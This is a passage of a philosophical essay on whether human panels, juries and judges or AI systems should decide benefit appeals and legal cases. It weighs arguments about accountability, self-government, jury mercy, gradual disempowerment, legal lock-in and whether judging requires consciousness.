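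Cox illustrates this with an invented case. Turner, a cybersecurity researcher, sees an empty self-driving car speeding towards a crowded junction. She hacks into it and forces it to turn, which saves the crowd but injures Primo, a cyclist. Primo sues. On one legal theory, he should get damages because Turner used him merely as a means of saving others. On another, public necessity is a complete defence, so he should get nothing. Judge Mann thinks each theory is 50% likely to be correct. Under either theory, the answer is obvious and a wrong ruling is a serious error.

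Neither ruling looks better to Cox, so he thinks he can rationally flip a coin. Suppose it favours Turner. If his opinion said that a coin had settled the case, he would knowingly be issuing a bad ruling, because the case isn't a toss-up under either theory. So he writes that public necessity is a complete defence, which may be correct, and leaves out that he decided by flipping a coin.

Cox argues that the same problem arises if the judge leans towards one theory, or breaks the tie by asking which party can better afford the loss. Some judges admit their uncertainty. Justice Potter Stewart wrote of obscenity that he knew it when he saw it, and he came to regret the remark. Cox concludes that the demand for a matching explanation gives no reason to prefer a human in the cases where explanations matter most. She doesn't accuse judges of wrongdoing or claim that machines explain themselves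 well.

Most of the tribunal's cases are more routine than Primo's. If a panel refuses a claimant because she has lived in the country for 11 months and the rule requires 24, that is all the explanation she needs. But a simple computer program could explain the refusal equally well, so the objection doesn't help the panels. Pasquale's argument holds up better, because Judge Mann listened to both sides and his opinion commits him to a rule that later litigants can hold him to. To use this defence, though, Pasquale's supporters would have to stop treating a judge's reasons as a report of what went on in his mind and treat them as commitments instead.

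### Cox's case against simply picking a standard

Cox uses the same uncertainty against the better-decision argument. Its supporters assume that somebody knows which decisions are better or that, if nobody does, somebody should pick a standard and let the machine apply it. She thinks simply picking one is irrational because it ignores how bad the result would be if a different standard were correct.

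Suppose the tribunal is 60% confident in a strict reading of "reasonably able to work" and 40% confident in a generous one, and a claimant qualifies only on the generous reading. A system built on the strict reading will refuse her. But if a wrongful refusal is three times as bad as a wrongful payment, the tribunal should pay her, for the same reason that it should pay the claimant with a 40% chance of entitlement. Unlike in that case, more evidence about her would not help, because the doubt is about the standard. This reasoning assumes that harms under the two readings can be compared on a single scale, which is open to dispute.

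Picking one reading can also lead to a choice that is worse on another reading and no better on any. On the strict reading, it may make no difference whether the tribunal asks for a doctor's letter before refusing someone. A system built on that reading might never request the letter, even though it could matter a great deal on the generous reading.

An engineer could build the uncertainty into the system, and Cox notes that researchers are already working on machines that remain unsure of their objectives and can answer "I don't know". Her objection is therefore strongest against a system with one fixed goal. But even a system that allows for uncertainty leaves open the question she regards as central, which is how much a single choice should cover. People could settle their uncertainty once for all cases, or separately for each case or issue, and these methods can give different answers.

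Suppose that to qualify, a claimant must be unable to work and have lived in the country long enough. An official finds three readings of the rules equally plausible.

| Reading of the rules | Unable to work? | Resident long enough? | Entitled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reading B | Yes | No | No |
| Reading C | No | Yes | No |

If he decides the issues one at a time, the claimant wins each issue on two of the three readings, so he pays her. If he decides the case as a whole, she isn't entitled on two of the three readings, so he refuses. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this paradox for courts with several judges, and Cox thinks it can also arise for a judge sitting alone.

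She says she doesn't know how much a choice should cover in general. For self-driving cars she favours rules set in advance, because there is no time to deliberate just before a crash. In courts, she suggests, the point may be to confront hard cases rather than avoid them. If the tribunal followed that suggestion, it would let the system apply settled standards and have panels decide appeals that depend on an unsettled one. The panels would keep that work only while the standard remained unsettled, since Cox argues for them without assuming that people judge better.

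### Someone to answer for the outcome

Whatever Primo thinks of the reasons for the ruling, he knows that Judge Mann made it. The philosopher John Tasioulas, whom Susienka cites as a supporter of a right to a human decision, argues that someone must be answerable for a court's decision in this way. Parsons and Rodman (2026) argue the same for medicine. An answerable person can be asked for reasons, blamed and required to put things right.

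Machines that learn can make it hard to find such a person. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she could control it and foresee what it would do. If a machine changes its behaviour as it learns, there may be no one who could do both. Suppose the tribunal's system wrongly refuses a claimant. Its designers may never have foreseen a case like hers, the president who bought it relied on good test results, and the clerk only posted the letter. It may be unfair to blame any of them, even though the error is serious.

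Susienka distinguishes her worry from that of a responsibility gap. That gap concerns mistakes, so in the tribunal it affects at most the 800 claimants whose cases the system gets wrong, while her worry also covers correct decisions. In her cases the responsible person is also easy to identify, because the judge or doctor already has duties to the individual. She objects that the judge or doctor has stopped carrying them out. A compensation scheme could therefore deal with the responsibility gap without answering her objection.

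An institution can often answer for its machines. The tribunal can apologise, reopen a case and pay compensation, as employers pay for harm their staff cause at work. If it knows the system errs in 8% of cases and uses it anyway, it has chosen to accept about 800 mistakes a year and can fairly be criticised for that choice. Individual judges are also less answerable than the argument suggests. Many legal systems protect them from being sued over their rulings, so a litigant harmed by a bad ruling usually has to appeal.

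Defenders can reply that institutions don't always accept responsibility for what their machines do. When Joseph Pintarich relied on a computer-generated letter, the Australian tax office successfully argued that nobody had made the decision the letter announced. Defenders can add that a panel member may be able to explain why she disbelieved a claimant, while the tribunal may be able to give only an error rate. The Australian case mainly shows that the law should bind institutions to their machines' decisions. The point about the panel member is harder to rebut, although a staff member who could investigate the case might give a proper answer.

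Simply putting an official's name on each decision would make matters worse. Susienka quotes a 2019 Council of Europe report in which Karen Yeung warns that people who supervise automated systems can become "moral crumple zones", absorbing the blame for systems they only partly control. If one official signed all 10,000 decisions over 200 working days, she would sign 50 a day, with about eight minutes for each. She could easily be blamed for mistakes she had little chance to prevent.

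The tribunal can therefore be answerable without a panel in every case, but it needs someone with the time and authority to investigate complaints, reverse decisions and switch the system off if it keeps making the same mistake. Claimants should know who that person is and be able to demand an answer.

### What a human decision costs in errors

On the original figures, the panels make 400 more mistakes than the system in 10,000 cases, or one more for every 25 claimants. Anyone who would keep the panels for every appeal has to believe that having people decide 25 cases is worth one additional wrong decision. That might be plausible if a mistake delays a small refund by a month, but it is much less plausible if a mistake makes someone homeless.

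This is awkward for Susienka, because she wants humans to decide where the stakes are highest, which is also where mistakes do the most harm. To defend panels there, she needs to show that the value of recognition rises with the stakes at least as fast as the harm of a mistake. She argues that it rises but gives no way to compare it with the harm, which is perhaps why she leaves where to draw the line to public deliberation.

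The reason a claimant is owed a human judge also affects whether she can waive one. If the tribunal owes her recognition or a hearing, she can presumably decline it and take the machine's quicker and more accurate answer. She has less authority to waive role-reversibility, because Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base it on equality among citizens. Even if she is happy for a machine to judge her, other citizens haven't agreed to live under a judge that can never be judged under the law in return.

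## The view that people should keep deciding for their own and their society's sake

If every claimant before the tribunal gave up her right to a panel and chose the quicker, more accurate system, none could complain that the tribunal had denied her respect. Some writers would still object, because they worry about the people who stop making decisions and the society those people live in. One worry is about self-government, since citizens who hand decisions to machines may lose control over the law and those who enforce it. Another is about judging itself, which may be worth doing even when a machine could do it.

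### Asking whether to follow the law

A panel member who applies a harsh rule to the woman in front of her may start to doubt the rule. Spaulding (2020), in *Is Human Judgment Necessary?*, treats this doubt as part of the job. He claims that in a free society, anyone who states what the law requires also raises the question of whether people should follow it. A machine might predict how judges would rule, but a prediction can't settle whether to obey the law. Susienka takes up his claim with the example of someone who refused to obey the US Fugitive Slave Act, which required people to help return those who had escaped slavery.

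Spaulding defends a doctrine of non-delegation, which would reserve some legal and social decisions for humans. American lawyers use the same name for the principle that Congress may not give away its power to make law. Spaulding also warns that systems designed to assist human judgment can subtly displace it.

Susienka argues that handing over grave decisions harms the people who would have made them as well as the people they affect. She relies on a 1937 essay by John Dewey, who thought democracy needs every mature person to help form the values by which people live together. People who feel shut out lose what he called "effective responsibility" for their society. Susienka expects something similar if AI systems work out our preferences from our data and then act for us. She mentions a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, and suspects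 that mistrust between people helps explain this support.

This is a prediction, and she offers no direct evidence that people feel less responsible once machines decide. Dewey's standard is also hard for the tribunal to meet. If each panel has three members and hears ten appeals a day for 200 days a year, the tribunal needs only 15 members. Everyone else has as little part in its decisions as they would if the machine decided. If citizens chosen by lot served for a week each, 600 of them could take part every year. But lay panels might make 700 extra mistakes a year, more than one for each citizen who took part.

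### Rule by algorithm

Citizens who never sit on a panel can still share in governing if they can follow its decisions and challenge them. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, fears that they will lose this ability too. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and limit how people can act on it. It could arise without machines seizing power, if officials adopted one useful program after another until nobody understood how the programs worked together.

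His illustration is an Amazon warehouse. Instead of shelving books with books, the company let software put each item wherever there was space. Workers can understand why this is efficient, but they can't find anything unless the software directs them. Danaher thinks public decisions could go the same way, and he sets out the danger as a short argument:

1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
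2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. Relying on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

He adds that a general description of a system isn't enough, because taxpayers who know only that software picks out likely tax evaders can't question the factors it uses. But he also cares about results, and grants that algorithms could catch more evaders and might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. So he looks for ways to keep people involved without dismantling the algorithms.

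None of these fully satisfies him. If a person reviews the system's decisions, she may need experts to explain how it works, and power then passes to the experts. If every citizen has an AI assistant to interpret the government's systems, citizens may simply do what their assistants suggest. He points to chess, where strong players made poor partners for computers because the players second-guessed the computers too often.

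The first premise is hard to apply, because few people today can follow pensions law or a long judgment. Danaher accepts this and calls our reliance on experts a compromise that we should overcome if we can. But if courts are legitimate despite that reliance, citizens need to understand only enough to spot a mistake and hold someone to account. A system that told a claimant which facts had counted against her, and which facts would have changed the decision, might meet that need better than a panel's brief letter.

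### What juries do with doubt

A criminal jury gives citizens the power to stop the state from punishing someone, which no explanation could give them. The film *Mercy* (2026) depicts a court without a jury. An AI judge gives a police officer a "guilt score" of 97.5% for murdering his wife, and he has to bring it down to 92% to survive. That threshold isn't absurd. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the reasoning for when the tribunal should pay a claimant implies that a court should convict when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

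Chakravarti, a professor of government who studies juries, argues that such a score leaves out much of what jurors do with doubt. They have to ask what kind of doubt they have as well as how much, because their doubt may mean they should talk longer or that the evidence isn't good enough. Judges explain "reasonable doubt" only briefly, so each jury also has to work out what it means.

She draws on the legal historian James Q. Whitman, who traces the standard to medieval Christians' fear of judging and punishing, which they thought belonged to God. Whitman suggests that requiring unanimity gave jurors "moral comfort" because twelve people shared the responsibility. This seems to conflict with Susienka's view that nobody bears the weight of a decision when responsibility is spread too thinly. But when a verdict has to be unanimous, any juror can block a conviction, so no juror who votes to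 convict can say the conviction would have happened without their vote.

A machine might also be able to tell missing evidence from conflicting evidence. If so, Chakravarti's better argument is that struggling with doubt reminds jurors of their own responsibility for the punishment. That reminder benefits a society that punishes people in its citizens' name, even if it makes no verdict more accurate.

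### Mercy and refusal to convict

Juries have also changed the law by showing mercy. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, and jurors often valued the goods at 39 shillings to save the thief. In 1830 a group of bankers asked Parliament to end the death penalty for forgery because juries were acquitting forgers rather than see them hang. Parliament had abolished it by 1837. Huq's reply that nobody has a right to mercy doesn't apply here, because the jurors' mercy not only helped defendants but also showed lawmakers that ordinary people would not enforce the penalty.

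Jurors who reject a law, or the way the state is using it, sometimes go further and acquit someone they believe is guilty, which lawyers call jury nullification. In 1670 a London jury refused to convict William Penn and William Mead, two Quakers on trial for preaching in the street. The judges fined the jurors and jailed those who wouldn't pay, until another court ruled that judges could not punish jurors for their verdict. In the 1850s some juries in the northern United States refused to convict people who had helped others escape slavery.

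But in 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted two white men of murdering Emmett Till, a Black boy of 14, and the men later told a magazine that they had killed him. The power to refuse lets jurors act on prejudice as well as conscience. Defenders can say that a jury can use this power only to free someone the state wants to punish, and can't invent a crime to punish her for. This gives people some protection against the state, but it didn't help Till's family.

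An engineer could make a machine lenient too, but whoever controlled it would decide when it was lenient and could change the setting if the results became inconvenient. A jury's refusal to convict limits the government's power only because the government doesn't control the jury.

### Officials who can say no

The same reasoning applies to officials. Suppose a minister secretly orders the tribunal to refuse every appeal from a region that voted against the government. With panels, 15 members must comply. If each has a 10% chance of refusing or exposing the order, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. If the tribunal instead uses a system run by two engineers, each with the same 10% chance, the figure is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The panels are a stronger safeguard in this example only because they involve more people.

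The assumption that the officials decide independently matters a great deal, because if all 15 owe their jobs to the minister, they may all obey. Officials can also refuse good orders, as many in the American South did when courts told them to desegregate schools.

The tribunal could get some of this protection without panels. It could require 15 people from different institutions to approve any change to the system, and it could publish each change and let outsiders test the results. The approvers could block a corrupt instruction, but they would not meet the claimants and might never notice that a lawful rule was cruel. The danger of bad orders is therefore a reason to give many people the power to stop the system, but it doesn't by itself show that a person should decide every appeal.

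In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the point to whole economies, cultures and states. People influence these institutions deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think the institutions also serve people because they can't function without human participation. States have needed soldiers, taxpayers and educated workers, which gave rulers reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even collecting taxes depends on most people paying willingly.

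If AI systems did the work and a state lived mainly on taxes from AI profits, its rulers would have less reason to give citizens a say. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each firm or agency would automate to keep up with the others. The companies that gained would have more money to influence politics, which would make the change harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually leave people unable to meet even their basic needs.

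This forecast is based on history and incentives, and nobody has yet measured such a decline. Oil states offer a rough comparison, since some get most of their revenue with little work from their citizens. Many are autocracies, but Norway has remained a democracy, so rulers can have other reasons to answer to their citizens.

Replacing 15 tribunal members would hardly change how much the state needs its people. The forecast is therefore a poor argument for keeping these panels, but the danger could go unnoticed because each replacement looks harmless. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, legislators should track how much of government they are automating in total, because no tribunal president can see or control that.

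### Could people set the rules and leave the cases to machines?

One objection is that citizens already govern themselves by making laws, so they don't also have to apply them. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a similar division of work for AI systems in general. People or institutions would keep the authority to set and revise a system's goals, while machines could carry out tasks, check results and make routine decisions. Li and colleagues would still require a human signature where the rules demand an answerable person, such as for judicial decisions. At the tribunal, Parliament could set the standard and the system could apply it. This arrangement might satisfy Dewey, who wanted people to take part in forming the values they live by.

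People often have to decide what a rule means in order to apply it. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) describes an experiment in which groups of programmers wrote software to enforce speed limits. Programs written to follow the letter of the law issued 498 tickets on average, while those written to follow its intent issued 1.5 for the same driving. The programmers had made different choices about how much measurement error to allow for and whether to count several violations close together as one.

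Even the programs that followed the letter of the law differed widely, with a standard deviation of 453 tickets. A legislature that passed a speed limit and left the rest to programmers would be letting them choose whether to issue hundreds of tickets or one or two. It could avoid this by debating and approving the details of the code, including the margin for error.

That would settle what the rule meant on the day the legislature approved it, but Crootof also worries that the law could then stop adapting. In common law systems, judges develop much of the law case by case, and it changes as they encounter new situations, absorb changing attitudes and eventually retire. A system trained on old decisions doesn't change in this way unless somebody updates it. Officials may not get round to it, or companies that profit from the old version may lobby against a new one. Crootof calls this technological–legal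 lock-in.

She doubts that a human supervisor would solve the problem. Institutions usually expect supervisors to overrule a system only in unusual cases, but when attitudes change, the system may produce unfair results in ordinary cases. She does see some value in lock-in, because a society might deliberately make a rule hard to change, much as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast. She also notes Volokh's suggestion that courts replace their AI judges every three years.

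A replacement system would still need something new to learn from. If the current system had decided every appeal for three years, all the recent decisions would be its own. Elections and surveys would show some of what people think about benefits, but not what they would decide after hearing a particular woman explain why she can't work.

The tribunal could deal with this by sending 500 randomly chosen appeals to panels each year. On the original figures, this would cause 20 more errors and cost an extra £199,000. Officials could then compare the panels' decisions with the system's, and if panels kept straining to avoid a rule, Parliament would find out, as it did from the verdicts in forgery cases. The 500 claimants could fairly complain that they faced a 12% risk of error for everyone else's benefit. The tribunal could spare them by having panels decide the same cases without legal effect,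 but panel members who know their decision changes nothing cannot use it to refuse to apply a rule.

The objection is therefore a good argument against having a person decide every case, but it doesn't show that people could stop deciding cases altogether and still govern through the rules.

### Judging as a practice

Some people think judging is also valuable for those who do it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre explains how it could be in *After Virtue* (1981). He defines a "practice" as a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, such as chess, farming or physics. He imagines an adult who offers a child sweets to play chess, and more sweets if the child wins. The child has good reason to cheat as long as he wants only the sweets, but once he comes to care about the skill and imagination that chess demands, cheating would deprive him of what he values in the game.

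The sweets are what MacIntyre calls an external good, because the child could get them in other ways. The particular kind of skill and imagination is an internal good, because people can gain it only by playing chess or a very similar game. MacIntyre also distinguishes practices from the institutions that support them. Institutions need money and power, and pursuing these can damage the practices.

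In the tribunal's case, a machine could provide correct and timely decisions. But doing the work may be the only way people can learn how to listen to a frightened witness or see why two similar cases differ. On this view, a tribunal that gave up its panels to save £3.98 million would be sacrificing a practice for an external good.

Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm describe a related loss in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021). This loss mirrors the responsibility gap, because it may be unclear who deserves credit when a machine does something good. Roughly, a person achieves something when her own effort and skill bring about a valuable result. A doctor who passes on a machine's diagnosis hasn't achieved it, even if she could have worked it out herself. As machines take over the difficult parts of a job, people have fewer chances to achieve anything in it, which would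 be a loss even if their skills didn't decline.

### What tennis and baseball wanted from their officials

Tennis has mostly treated line judges as a way of getting calls right, and replaced them when it had a better one. A line judge decides only whether the ball landed in or out. In 2025 the men's tour moved to electronic calls across its events, and Wimbledon dropped its line judges after 147 years. The French Open kept its line judges that year, and chair umpires still run the matches.

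The change didn't remove human error. At Wimbledon that summer, an operator accidentally switched off part of the system during a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal. Kartal hit a ball out when Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning the game, but the machine made no call. The chair umpire had the point replayed, although television pictures showed the ball was clearly out, and Pavlyuchenkova lost the game.

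Major League Baseball could also have let machines call every pitch, which it tried in the minor leagues. For the 2026 season it chose a compromise in which the umpire behind the plate still decides whether a pitch is a strike, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately ask for a machine's ruling. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the umpire was right.

In the trials, players and coaches preferred a challenge system to full automation. Challenges also preserve the skill of "framing", catching a borderline pitch so that it looks like a strike, which would be worthless if a machine called every pitch. Baseball seems to have regarded the umpire partly as a source of correct calls and partly as someone whose judgment players compete to influence.

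Baseball also had to rewrite its strike zone rule for the machine, as the programmers did with the speed limit. The machine's zone is a flat rectangle from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height, which is more exact than any zone umpires had applied.

A sport is free to keep some errors if players and fans think they make a better game. The players have agreed to play, and a pitch is a strike only because the rules of baseball say so. A benefit claimant didn't choose to take part in a contest, and she may lose her home if the panel is wrong. The tribunal's members are therefore more like line judges than umpires. Jurors are closer to umpires, because many people value a trial partly as something that citizens do together.

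### Whose benefit counts

The panels' 400 extra errors a year come to about 27 for each of the 15 members. A member who defended those errors because she found the job fulfilling would be putting her own interests ahead of the claimants'.

MacIntyre's followers can reply that the good internal to judging is excellence in doing justice, and that a judge's satisfaction is only a by-product. But a judge who cares about doing justice has good reason to give claimants the more accurate process, just as a doctor who cares about healing would use a better test even if it made her own skill unnecessary. The reply therefore gives the tribunal less reason to keep human judges.

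Defenders of this view could also say that society needs some people who know how to judge, because those people will have to set standards and notice when the system goes wrong. This is a better reply, but it means the skill is valuable because it helps later claimants, so the reply depends on whether people with the skill improve decisions.

People can also pursue such skills where their mistakes harm nobody else. Chess players kept playing after computers began to beat them, and law students argue invented cases in moot courts. A moot court isn't quite the same as judging, because the verdict changes nobody's life, but losing that experience is a small harm compared with a wrongful refusal. If panels and the system were equally accurate, the value of the activity could reasonably decide the matter, though claimants would still have to accept a nine-month wait.

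The argument from self-government can answer this objection more directly, since claimants are citizens too and gain from living under a state that can't easily turn on them. But when panels decide benefit appeals, everyone shares that protection while only claimants suffer the extra errors. A jury is different because the defendant is the first to gain from having twelve people who can refuse to convict.

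## The view that judging requires consciousness

A juror who refuses to convict often does so because something about the case strikes her as wrong. Some writers doubt that anything can strike a machine as wrong, because they think machines have no experiences. On their view, a system could match the tribunal's panels in all 10,000 appeals, down to the wording of its letters, without judging anybody.

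### The argument in steps

The law professor Joshua Davis sets out this view for courts. Davis (2019), in *Artificial Wisdom?*, says he is offering only the beginnings of an argument, which has these steps:

1. Some decisions that judges and officials make require moral judgment.
2. Moral judgment requires a first-person point of view, which means being a subject who experiences the world and chooses how to act in it.
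3. Machines have no first-person point of view.
4. Machines can therefore imitate moral judgment but can't exercise it.

Davis gives the first three steps. Avery spells out the fourth, that a machine's rulings only simulate legal judgment, however well they read.

Davis assumes that machines will eventually describe, predict and persuade better than any person. He doubts that this will help them with values because, like David Hume, he thinks facts alone may never tell us what we ought to do. In his view, a machine that starts with no grasp of values would still have none if it became a thousand times more intelligent.

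The first step is fairly secure. Legal philosophers disagree about whether judges need moral judgment to work out what the law is. Ronald Dworkin thought they did, because a judge has to ask both which reading fits the existing law and which best justifies it. Joseph Raz thought that social facts alone determine what the law is. But he accepted that judges sometimes have to apply moral standards that aren't part of the law, just as a British court may have to apply Polish law without making it part of British law. On either theory, a panel may be making a moral judgment when it decides whether a claimant could "reasonably" work, but not when it counts her months of residence.

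Davis warns that the question of which readings fit the law is hard to separate from the question of which reading is best justified. Before a judge interprets a statute, she has to decide whether to rely on its words, its history or its purpose, and that choice already involves both questions. The tribunal might therefore have trouble leaving the first question to the system and the second to people.

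For the second step, Davis argues that science can't detect values in the physical world, so somebody with a point of view has to supply them. Programmers can give a machine general principles, or examples of right decisions to learn from. They can also have it adjust the principles and examples to fit each other, a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium, but then people must supply both, along with a way of settling conflicts between them. The machine will need people's help again if circumstances change or if their original judgments were mistaken. There may still be correct answers to moral questions that only a being with experiences can recognise, so Davis doesn't conclude that morality is a matter of opinion.

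This shows that a machine's values have to come from somewhere and currently come from people. The tribunal could meet that requirement by having people set the standard and revise it every year. To show that each appeal needs a conscious decider, Davis would have to show that a machine can never correct the values it was given, the way people correct some of what their parents taught them. Davis (2022) makes a prediction close to this in a later article, *Of Robolawyers and Robojudges*. He expects machines to get better at working out how to reach a goal but not at forming goals, so he would welcome machine lawyers but resist machine judges. A machine that formed sensible goals would disprove this prediction even if it felt nothing.

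Davis also quotes the philosopher John Searle's claim that nothing can be important except to a conscious being. That may well be true of the person whose interests are at stake, since losing a home matters because of what it does to someone's life. But the claimant in every appeal is already a conscious being, so Searle's claim alone doesn't show that the decider must be conscious too.

Davis is most cautious about the third step. He points out that we seem able to explain computers in purely physical terms, while science has not yet explained experience. He also accepts that machines might have experiences one day. Even if no machine does, the first two steps leave open what exactly a judge needs experience for.

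### Four capacities under one name

The phrase "first-person point of view" can cover several capacities. A panel member might have experiences, understand the claimant's letter, care whether the tribunal treats her rightly, and be a moral agent who can act for moral reasons and take responsibility. Someone can have experiences without having the others:

| Capacity | Someone who has experiences but lacks it |
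|---|---|
| Understanding the case | A panel member who can't read the language of the file |
| Caring about the outcome | A bored official who wants to go home |
| Moral agency | A toddler |

Proving that a machine is conscious would therefore not show that it can judge. The argument from consciousness also depends on the claim that nothing can understand, care or act for moral reasons unless it has experiences.

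Davis suggests that the law applies only to conscious actors capable of moral agency, and mentions that we don't prosecute animals. But most people think dogs feel pain, and we excuse a dog because it can't act for moral reasons. Companies are a harder case for him because courts hold them responsible although nobody thinks a company feels anything. Davis could reply that companies act only through people, who have feelings.

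Searle's Chinese Room (1980), the best-known thought experiment in this debate, is about understanding. Searle imagines someone who knows no Chinese locked in a room. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows an English rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to pass back. His answers would convince a native speaker that he knows Chinese, yet he doesn't know what any of the symbols mean. Searle concludes that a computer could likewise manipulate words perfectly without understanding them.

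The man in Searle's Chinese room is conscious but doesn't understand Chinese, so the example can't show that a machine fails because it lacks experience. Searle argued that simulating a mind isn't enough to have one, not that no machine could ever be conscious. Critics often reply that the man is only one part of the system and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Davis observes that neither side has persuaded the other.

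If a panel member used such a rulebook to decide an appeal written in a language she couldn't read, the claimant could complain that nobody had understood the letter. Learning that the panel member had lain awake worrying about the case would not comfort the claimant much.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, is more concerned with caring. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he distinguishes reckoning, the kind of calculation computers excel at, from judgment, which he thinks requires a commitment to the world itself. A person with judgment cares whether a file is true and will check if something looks wrong, while a system that only reckons just processes it. The official who discovered that a background check had wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor seems to have had judgment in this sense.

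Smith doesn't rule out machines that could judge, but he thinks current methods won't produce them. Part of what he describes would affect results, since a system that never questions its files should make more mistakes when the files are wrong. The tribunal could test this by planting errors in some files. If the system noticed as many of these errors as the panels did, Smith could still say that it didn't care, but the claimants would get the same protection.

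### Why an imitation might not be good enough

Davis concludes that people still have a role in legal decisions because those decisions need moral judgment. But the four steps show at most that machines imitate moral judgment. Anyone who uses this argument to keep the panels has to add that an imitation isn't good enough, even when it reaches the right answer.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued this in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions, and it alarmed him that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. John McCarthy, a pioneer of AI, had asked what judges know that we can't tell a computer, and Weizenbaum thought it was obscene even to ask. In his view, people learn what matters by growing up among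 other people, so a computer's intelligence will always be alien to human concerns. He thought there were tasks we shouldn't give computers even if they could do them.

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser make two objections to weapons that choose their own targets. The first is that nobody can reduce morality to rules that a machine could follow, so fighting a war requires moral judgment that machines lack. The second is that even a weapon that always chose correctly wouldn't be acting for the right reasons. They compare such a weapon to a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity, and to a sociopath who is unmoved by the harm he does. Most people would be uneasy about sending either soldier, even if he killed only legitimate targets.

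The tribunal's system has no hatred of claimants, so it is more like the sociopath. But much of the unease about either soldier comes from the suspicion that he will do something terrible when nobody is watching. Someone certain that he wouldn't might still think badly of him as a person, but it is less clear that his targets would have an extra complaint. The objection is also easier to accept if a decent soldier would be just as accurate. If the decent soldier would kill more civilians by mistake, those civilians' families could reasonably ask why his motives mattered so much.

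Peter Quinlan, the Chief Justice of Western Australia, raised a similar worry about law in a lecture in August 2026. He said he feared that AI might one day produce fairer and more predictable outcomes than human judges. In *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night*, Neilson (2026) reports that Quinlan based his case for human judges on qualia, the philosophers' term for what an experience, such as seeing red, feels like.

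Quinlan asked Claude to rewrite Gerard Manley Hopkins's poem "Spring and Fall", in which a young girl cries over leaves but is really grieving about mortality, as a song by the Australian musician Nick Cave. Claude's version referred to the death of Cave's son Arthur. Quinlan thought this would be close to offensive if a computer program hadn't written it, because Claude was using Cave's tragedy with no sense of what a tragedy feels like. But a human songwriter with ordinary feelings who used Cave's grief for an exercise might be just as tasteless, so this example doesn't isolate what experience contributes.

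Quinlan added that even a conscious machine wouldn't know what it is like to be human. He and Weizenbaum therefore want judges to have lived a human life as well as being conscious. It is hard to say how similar that life has to be to the life of the person being judged. A judge who has always been healthy and rich can rule on the benefits of someone who is neither. If being human is enough to qualify that judge, Quinlan needs to explain what all humans share that a judge can't learn from other people's accounts.

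He also predicts that law without human experience would eventually become unrecognisable and inhumane. This worry is about long-term results, much like Crootof's worry that automated law could stop adapting. Sending a random sample of appeals to panels would help with both worries without requiring a panel in every case.

### Removing only the experience

One can find out what experience itself contributes by holding everything else fixed. Suppose the same claimant brings the same appeal in two possible worlds. In each, a decider hears her for 42 minutes, refuses her claim, gives the same reasons and answers her questions in the same words. She has the same right of appeal in both, and the same office will correct the decision if it is wrong. The only difference is that the decider has experiences in one world and, in the other, is what philosophers call a zombie, a being that behaves like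 a conscious person but feels nothing.

The claimant can observe no difference. She is no more likely to receive a wrong decision, and she has the same grounds for challenging it. But if the decider tells her, "I can see how hard this has been for you", the sympathy is real in only one of the two worlds. Susienka would add that an official should be moved by a grave decision, and in the second world the decider was not.

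A difference that someone never discovers can still matter to her. Suppose a woman's friends secretly despise her but always treat her kindly. Many people would say that her life is worse than she thinks. But friendship consists partly of what friends feel about each other, and it isn't obvious that judging consists partly of what judges feel. A claimant can't demand that a panel like her. The comparison has little force for a decision about a £50 overpayment. It is more persuasive for a life sentence, because it is disturbing to think that whoever imposed the sentence had no awareness of what it meant.

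A tribunal could remove part of the problem by telling claimants that a machine will decide and by not having the machine claim to feel sorry. The remaining problem would be that the machine feels nothing. On the original figures, keeping the panels for that reason means one more wrong decision for every 25 claimants. It would be hard to explain to someone who received one of those decisions that she lost her home for the sake of a difference no one could have detected.

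Avery considers a more radical doubt, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that consciousness may be a kind of illusion. If so, people and machines may differ less than they seem to. Avery replies that people would still treat reasons as their own and accept praise and blame, which AI systems so far don't claim to do. But that reply makes moral agency the important difference, and this difference would hold whether or not experience was an illusion.

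### A human judge who feels nothing

Zombies are hypothetical, but some real people feel very little for others. Suppose a brain injury leaves a judge without sympathy or remorse. She stays on the bench for 20 years and decides 5,000 cases, listening to both sides and explaining every ruling. When she retires, she tells a newspaper that no defendant ever moved her.

Some of those defendants would feel cheated. But few lawyers would treat her 5,000 rulings as void, and an appeal court would ask whether she had made mistakes. Courts don't treat strong feeling as a condition of a valid verdict, since they often instruct jurors not to let sympathy sway them. This judge still sees, hears and thinks, so she satisfies Davis's second step, and a requirement of consciousness wouldn't exclude her. Anyone who objects to her is objecting to her not caring.

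Now suppose she had no experiences at all. The second step then implies that she never made a moral judgment in her career, even though every transcript would be the same. Davis could accept this and say that 5,000 people never received the judgment the law had promised them. He could add that the case is far-fetched, because we have good reason to think other people are conscious and much weaker reason to think a machine is. That is a fair point about whom to appoint, but it doesn't identify what those 5,000 people lost.

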